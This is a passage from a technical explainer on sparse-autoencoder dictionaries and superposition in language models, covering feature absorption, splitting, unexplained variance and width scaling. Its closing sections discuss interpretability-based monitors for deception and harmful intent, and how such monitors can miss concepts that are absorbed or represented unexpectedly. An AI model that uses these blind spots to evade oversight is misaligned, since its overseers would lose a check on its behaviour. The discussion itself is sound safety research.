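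Later releases cover more layers and models, and the Gemma Scope 2 suite has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) advertises the suite as "full coverage at scale", which refers to models and layers rather than features. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), most layers have dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers per model have one with a million. If all the latents in that widest dictionary were live and the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over, it would have features for concepts mentioned as rarely as about once per million tokens.

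Dictionaries that span several layers need even more weights, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. The ones in Gemma Scope 2 have at most a million latents, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) used 10 million across an 18-layer model. Both are smaller than the 34-million-latent dictionary of 2024, which itself lacked features for a large share of London's boroughs.

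### Missing and merged features

A dictionary with too few latents can't represent every feature. Omitting a feature raises the average error in proportion to how often the feature occurs, so training omits rare features first. This makes the dictionary look better than it is, because researchers are likely to test it on common examples.

A small dictionary can also distort the features it keeps. Suppose half of all French texts mention Paris, no other texts do, and the "French" and "Paris" features have orthogonal directions of length one. The dictionary has only one latent for both, which is active with value 1 on every French text. If the latent's direction is the true "French" direction, the squared error is 0 on French texts that don't mention Paris and 1 on those that do, an average of 0.5. Adding half of the "Paris" direction makes the error 0.25 on every French text. Training on reconstruction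 error therefore favours a latent that mixes the two directions, although "French" alone determines when it is active.

Researchers call this hedging. Shi and colleagues report that it gets stronger as dictionaries get narrower, and that allowing too few active latents per input also mixes correlated features. A merged latent can be correct if the network itself merged the features, as toy models sometimes do. Reconstruction scores can't show whether the network or the dictionary merged them.

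### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. The "December and Christmas" latent in the earlier example does this, because the "December" latent is inactive on texts that mention both. Similarly, a latent for the word "short" can include the direction for "starts with S". The "starts with S" latent can then stay inactive on that word, so the reconstruction uses one fewer active latent and is no less accurate.

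Shi and colleagues describe a case that David Chanin and others found in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

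Absorption makes a dictionary look more complete than it is. A researcher who looks for "starts with S" will find a latent with a clean description and convincing examples, but it won't respond to every word that starts with S. A monitor built on a latent for a more serious concept could likewise miss some instances of that concept.

A larger dictionary doesn't fix absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the average absorption rate rose with dictionary size, to about 35%, though this figure depends on several hand-set thresholds and covers only first letters. More data may not help either. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, absorption rose with the number of distinct activations at two of the three dictionary sizes tested. The Matryoshka autoencoder avoids the increase with dictionary size. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, so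 general latents can't stay inactive on inputs that specific latents also cover.

### Why larger dictionaries split features

The 1-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million version had two, and the 34-million version had eleven, each for something more specific. The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. Extra latents therefore go partly to new features and partly to finer versions of old ones, and we can't tell from the total how many went to each.

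The training objective can reward splitting a feature into more and more latents indefinitely. For example, suppose a feature's values lie on a circle, like the days of the week, and a dictionary covers it with N evenly spaced latents, activating one at a time. The nearest latent is at most 180/N degrees away, so the unexplained share of the squared length is at most sin²(180°/N). Seven latents leave up to 19% unexplained, 14 leave up to 5% and 28 leave up to 1.3%. The error never reaches zero, so adding another latent always reduces it a little, even though the feature occupies only two dimensions.

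Splitting can happen without any such structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and others, who generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Even with unlimited data, the larger dictionary would have a lower loss than the one with a latent for each cluster.

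Shi and colleagues also report that Patrick Leask and others tested whether some dictionary size gives basic units. When they took latents from a larger dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, its squared error fell by about 10%, so it had been incomplete. But the larger dictionary contained compounds of simpler units. A second autoencoder, trained on 49,152 latent directions from GPT-2, explained 55% of their variance by combining about four items per latent from a list of 2,304. There may therefore be no single correct dictionary size.

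A method whose count levels off would be more promising. One possible method splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. In a language model with 67 million parameters, Lucius Bushnaq and others found 6,500 to 7,000 live components whether they started with half as many candidates as in their main run or four times as many. In the same comparison, the number of live latents in dictionary-based methods grew with the size of the dictionary. A stable count doesn't prove completeness, since a method can miss the same things every time, and components of weights aren't features. But with a stable count, the answer doesn't depend on the number of candidates chosen at the start.

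### What the reconstructions leave out

Every dictionary for a large model leaves part of the activations unexplained, and researchers call this remainder dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give their fit for the unexplained share of variance as

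0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. If the curve held that far, a thousandfold increase beyond a million latents would explain only another 3% of the variance.

Some of a dictionary's error can be predicted linearly from the activations. If a dictionary missed every feature in some subspace, its error would be the part of the activations in that subspace, which is a linear function of them. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the activations. It explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

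In the middle layers, only the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The rest stayed roughly constant at a given number of active latents, which suggests that it isn't made of features that a larger dictionary would capture. Autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents were slightly harder to describe. These differences are modest but support the same conclusion. Replacing the encoder with a more powerful iterative method, while keeping the dictionary fixed, reduced the total error by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

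The constant in the fit is empirical, and part of it may come from limiting the number of active latents. If 200 features are active and the dictionary can use only 60 latents at a time, enlarging the dictionary won't remove the shortfall. Koriagin and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their formula for dictionaries with 32 active latents predicts that explained variance can't exceed 76.0%, no matter how many latents or how much data they use. A dictionary of only 32,000 latents on the same layer reached 76.3% with about 100 active, but it also used a different activation function.

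The Welch bound doesn't explain the constant, although both are lower limits on an error. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to the error in feature values under a linear readout, while dark matter is the error in reconstructing activations with a nonlinear encoder. Adding latents to a dictionary also doesn't change the network's own ratio of features to dimensions.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

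Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary must have learned the right directions to score well. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

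| Score | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features, and no evidence that it has found all of them. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept closely enough by chance to score well on detecting it.

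Latents kept "near random" could still learn a good deal about particular features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature direction orthogonal to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that is a very large overlap in thousands of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also froze the directions completely, which lowered explained variance to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to between 0.57 and 0.62. Detection of named concepts hardly changed, so the detection score is the least informative about directions.

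Shi and colleagues note a further test, on which frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. It measures whether editing a few latents in GPT-2 can change which person's name the model predicts in sentences where one person gives something to another. Learned directions therefore carry real information that the commonly reported scores mostly don't measure.

### Tests that bear on completeness

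Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery exactly by planting known features in artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When feature frequencies varied widely, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common, the three weaker designs recovered only features active on at least about 3% of inputs, which is about 90 times 1 divided by the number of latents.

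This shows that a dictionary of the right size can reconstruct well and still miss most features, but it doesn't give a recovery rate for language models. The artificial layer is very crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. By Donoho and Tanner's formula, ℓ1 minimisation would need about 139 dimensions to recover the values exactly, even if the directions were known. When all features were equally common, TopK still recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three of 3,200. The training method can therefore matter as much as the size of the dictionary.

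Checks for known concepts, like the search for London boroughs, can prove that a real network's dictionary is incomplete, provided that the network represents the concept. Board games make that condition easy to verify. Shi and colleagues describe tests by Adam Karvonen and others on a network trained on chess games, where the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for having latents that identify properties of the board. Linear readouts trained with labels scored 0.98, so the information was present in the network and the dictionaries missed much of it. Dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.11, so little of the 0.48 was due to chance.

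Passing such a check proves much less. If a dictionary contains all of 100 features drawn at random from the network's full list, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of the full list. In the running example, that still allows about 30,000 missing features. Researchers also can't draw a random sample, because they don't have the full list. They instead choose concepts that people have names for, which are probably more common than average and so more likely to have latents.

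Training a second dictionary from a different random start doesn't solve this problem. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another of the same size. But if both dictionaries leave out rare features for the same reason, comparing them won't reveal those features.

The remaining approach tests whether the omitted part affects the network's behaviour. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Engels and colleagues added the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error back separately, and each improved prediction roughly in proportion to its size. The unpredictable part therefore isn't just noise, because the network uses it too.

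Tracing a computation through the network also measures how much a dictionary misses. Shi and colleagues report that in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output passed through the parts that the 10 million latents failed to explain. The figure was 63% with separate dictionaries for each layer and the same total number of latents. These are percentages of weighted paths, so they aren't comparable with shares of variance.

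Variance can be a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wes Gurnee and others that split each concept's activation vector into two components. One component contained only 6–7% of the variance and consisted of a few directions chosen for their effect on the model's later words. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the other component. A reconstruction that explains 94% of the variance could therefore omit most of what affects an answer.

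Behavioural tests can show that a dictionary is good enough for the inputs they cover, which is more attainable than listing every feature. But omitting a rare feature barely changes the average loss over ordinary text. If the omission raises the loss by 10 on the one token in a billion where the feature is active, the average loss rises by 0.00000001. To detect the omission, a researcher has to test texts that contain the feature, and therefore has to suspect that it exists.

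## What changes as models grow

Larger language models tend to have wider layers, and every limit on packing depends on width. Doubling the running example's width to 8,192 dimensions halves the average squared overlap but raises the other limits by factors of 1.4 to 28,000.

### Doubling the width

| Quantity | Held fixed | 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap, lower limit | A million features | 0.000243 | 0.000121 |
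| Directions from the random construction | Overlaps below 0.1 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| Active features, tied readout, typical inputs | A million random directions, all errors below 1/2 with 99% probability | 26 | 53 |
| Active features, any linear readout, every combination | A million features, all errors below 1/2 | At most 32 | At most 45 |
| ANDs that one square weight matrix can specify | A million input features, 16 bits per weight | 6.9 million | 27.6 million |

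When features far outnumber dimensions, the lower limit on their average squared overlap is close to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so doubling d halves the limit. Adding more features hardly changes it. For two million features in 8,192 dimensions, the limit is 0.000122, almost the same as for one million.

The number of possible directions grows fastest. The random construction gives exp(dμ²/4) directions, so doubling d squares the count if the overlap limit μ stays fixed. If μ instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the count from the random construction stays the same as d grows. At μ = 1/√d, the upper limit is d(d + 2)/2, which only about quadruples when d doubles.

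On typical inputs, the number of active features k that dot products can read is proportional to the layer's width d. If the readout has to work for every combination of k features, d must grow as k², so doubling the width multiplies k by only about √2, from 32 to 45 by the Welch argument. With nonlinear decoders, doubling the width slightly more than doubles k, because a wider layer also has fewer features per dimension. For example, Donoho and Tanner's formula gives an increase from about 372 to about 850 for ℓ1 minimisation on typical inputs.

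A layer with twice as many inputs and outputs has four times as many weights, so at the same depth and precision the weights can specify about four times as many new features.

### Overlap and neural scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. Liu and colleagues proposed that overlap between features explains part of this pattern. If interference causes prediction errors and the average squared overlap is about 1/d, the loss from interference should also be proportional to 1/d.

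Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the toy autoencoder with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. Networks usually train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. By strengthening or reversing this decay, they could control how many features the network represented.

With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss depended on the combined frequency of those it left out. Suppose the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/nᵃ, with a above 1. If the network represents one feature per dimension, the loss falls in proportion to 1/dᵃ⁻¹, where d is the number of dimensions, so the exponent depends on the data. With other frequency patterns, the loss didn't follow a power law.

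With reversed weight decay, the network represented every feature, and its loss fell as about 1/d for a wide range of frequency patterns. The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies fell steeply (a above 1.5), and it was then about 2(a − 1), apparently because rare features with large overlaps caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in experiments but did not derive it.

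They then studied four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and fitted the loss as a power of width plus a term that doesn't depend on model size. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% if that loss were inversely proportional to width. An indirect estimate of the exponent from Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind trained to measure scaling laws, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

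Matching exponents don't show that interference causes the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements describe only the output weights and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so finding this pattern in trained models is weak evidence for the theory. The models also get deeper as they get wider, so a fit on width alone attributes any benefit of depth to width.

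Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted the effects of width, depth and amount of data separately, using about 200 Chinchilla results. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. This makes a loss term proportional to 1/width more credible, but several other theories also lead to a power law in width. A more direct test would change the overlap between features or their frequencies in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

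Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix the width exponent at 1, while the data affect only the coefficient. They set the exponents in their formulas in advance, then fitted the formulas to the Pythia and Chinchilla models. The Pythia fit is a weak test of the width term, because it adjusts three numbers to match the final losses of six models. They call the Pythia evidence on width less conclusive and say the hypothesis needs more verification. The main rival view is that power laws in the data cause the power laws in the loss, as in the toy model with strong weight decay.

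Another follow-up, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), varied training time instead of width. Its model passed 1,024 features through a narrower layer with fixed random directions. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/time regardless of the feature frequencies. Superposition again made the exponent less dependent on the data, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation for width.

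### When extra width adds features

Liu and colleagues had to adjust weight decay to make their toy networks represent every feature. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied what happens when training determines how many features are represented. They gave a toy autoencoder 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average, and varied its width.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and others had vectors of almost zero length, although all the features were equally common. Widening the network mostly increased the number of features with vectors of substantial length, and the loss fell slowly. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the width.

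The critical width grows as k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the total, the same rate as in compressed sensing. Guo and colleagues explain that leaving a feature out adds the same error at any width, but the error from interference when it is included falls as the layer widens. The critical width is roughly where the two errors are equal. For 100 active features out of a million, k ln(m/k) is about 920, so a 4,096-dimensional layer would be above the critical width unless the unknown constant factor is larger than about 4.4. This assumes that all features are equally common. When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, the critical width increased, and narrow networks tended to leave out the rare ones.

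These experiments support opposite expectations about whether wider networks are easier to interpret. Above the critical width, the network represents every feature, so extra width reduces the interference between them. With random directions and 20 active features of value 1, for example, the typical error of a tied readout falls from 0.070 in 4,096 dimensions to 0.049 in 8,192. Below the critical width, a wider network represents more features in total and more per dimension. A larger language model might also learn properties that a smaller one never represented, which would raise the critical width.

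The number of features can grow a lot without adding much interference. If the nth most common feature is active with probability 1/n, going from a million features to a billion raises the average number active at once only from about 14 to 21. By the typical-case bound, a layer would need to be only about twice as wide to read the features equally reliably. But a dictionary with one latent per feature would need a thousand times as many latents. Under this law, features could therefore become easier to read individually while becoming harder to list completely.

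### Width at a fixed number of parameters

The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so doubling the width without adding parameters means cutting the depth to a quarter. In Liu and Gore's formula, loss is lowest for a given number of parameters when limited width contributes twice as much loss as limited depth. Doubling the width from there, with the number of parameters fixed, would halve the loss from limited width and quadruple the loss from limited depth, raising their sum by two thirds.

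Their formula also implies that the best ratio of width to depth stays constant, so doubling the width at that ratio takes eight times as many parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found a different pattern when they trained language models of 152 shapes. The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, so the best width grew only as the power 0.27. At that rate, doubling the width would take about 13 times as many parameters. Their largest models had only 50 million parameters, so the trend may not hold for large ones. However, Liu and colleagues observed that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to grow mainly in depth. If so, growth at that scale changes the bounds for a single layer less than the parameter counts suggest.

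### Measurements across model sizes

Guha found that among models whose embeddings overlap little, wider models tended to have less overlap. Guha suggests that wider models may separate directions cleanly instead of packing in as many as possible, but only a handful of the models had more than 6,000 dimensions. Random vectors also overlap less as dimensions increase. Their estimated overlap, using Guha's rule of the mean plus two standard deviations, falls from 0.044 in 2,048 dimensions to 0.022 in 8,192.

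The two Llama 2 models for which Guha reports separate results go against the trend. The estimate rises from 0.0645 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.0996 for the 70-billion-parameter one. It is about 2 times the value for random vectors of the same width in the smaller model and about 4.5 times in the larger one.

Dictionaries give a more direct comparison. In the best-known one, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that share GPT-4's design. With 32 active latents, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. If larger models have more features active at once, though, the fixed limit of 32 disadvantages them in a way that a larger dictionary can't fix.

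Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

*SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, found the opposite pattern. The 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B gave almost no interpretable features for the task, while even the smallest dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave good ones. Both results can be right, because a larger model may represent a particular instruction more clearly while having many more features that a dictionary fails to capture.

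Dictionary size complicates such comparisons. In *SAIF*, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 latents helped considerably with Gemma 2 2B. But in *FADE* (2025), which measures how well descriptions match latents, the same increase didn't by itself improve the match for Gemma dictionaries. The suggested reason is that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, making their latents harder to describe.

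In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 dictionaries from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Larger dictionaries reduced the error faster in some layers than in others, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. In artificial data, the rate of reduction depended on how many dimensions the data varied in locally, while curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Someone comparing one layer from each model could therefore mistake a difference between layers for an effect of model size.

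Automated scores for descriptions of latents are an even weaker basis for comparing small and large models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used models with 160 million and 8 billion parameters to test how stable the scores are. Choices such as the text corpus, the example passages and the model that writes the descriptions accounted for most of the variation. A difference in scores between a small and a large model may therefore come from the scoring procedure.

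The evidence doesn't show whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret overall. A better test would be to train the same type of dictionary at matched layers across one model family, let the number of active latents vary, and measure how many known features each dictionary recovers.

### The hope of listing every feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave a safety reason for studying superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and saw listing all its features as a promising step. With a full list, researchers could check a claim against every feature, including those nobody had thought to look for. The team aimed to show that "deception" features play no part in particular computations. They didn't expect a model to lack such features, since a model that understands the world has to represent deception.

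The bounds make it harder to check a model for dangerous behaviour by listing its stored features, but don't rule it out. They can't be used to show that a list is complete, and doubling the width at a fixed overlap limit enormously increases the number of directions a list might miss. Even a complete list would leave out much of what later layers could compute from the stored features, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on a combination of harmless ones.

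Reading the listed features on every input is a further problem, because the limits on linear readouts apply even if researchers know every direction.

### Monitoring without a full list

Many safety tasks require only a few features. A monitor for "this text asks for help with a cyberattack" needs one reliable readout, which researchers can train on labelled examples without finding the other features.

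The requirements for such a monitor are also easier to meet. In the running example, with random directions, a tied readout and ε = 1/2, the typical-case bound guarantees at most a 1% chance of an error in one chosen reading with up to 96 active features, compared with 26 when all million readings must be right. If the chance of an error in the chosen reading must be at most one in a million, the bound allows 35 active features. The worst-case limit also guarantees only that some feature in the layer fails, which may not be the one researchers monitor.

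Sarkar and Deka (2026) provide some evidence in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* that even narrow layers can retain broad properties. They trained smaller models to imitate Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, and tested linear readouts for six properties, such as whether a text is in French or about medicine. In a model with only 128 dimensions, the readout for French was 98.9% accurate, compared with 99.4% in the original. Accuracy on the six properties changed by 1.3 percentage points on average, although the narrow model matched the original's predictions much less closely than a full-width copy did.

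Sarkar and Deka attribute the poorer imitation to the loss of about 25,000 fine-grained features, but they predicted this number from a capacity formula and didn't check which features the narrow model had lost. Their six properties are also far broader than many that a safety monitor would need to detect.

A model may represent a property without using it, so a readout alone can't explain a chosen behaviour. Researchers also have to trace which features affect the behaviour and change those features to test the explanation. They can restrict this work to inputs where the behaviour occurs, which activate only a small fraction of the features. They can also measure how much of the computation their explanation leaves out, as Ameisen and colleagues did for their 18-layer model.

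This approach gives up the main attraction of a full list, the chance to find problems nobody had anticipated. A monitor for deception can miss a harmful plan that doesn't involve deception, or one that the model represents in a way absent from the training examples. More monitors cover more known risks, but researchers still have to think of each risk.

When OpenAI released Gao and colleagues' results in June 2024, it suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. His goal for 2027 was to detect most model problems reliably, which doesn't require finding every feature.

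Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. In its tests, linear readouts trained with labels had detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than the autoencoders did, especially when the prompts differed from the training examples. The company still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. Researchers can use them to study particular behaviours even if the dictionaries are incomplete.
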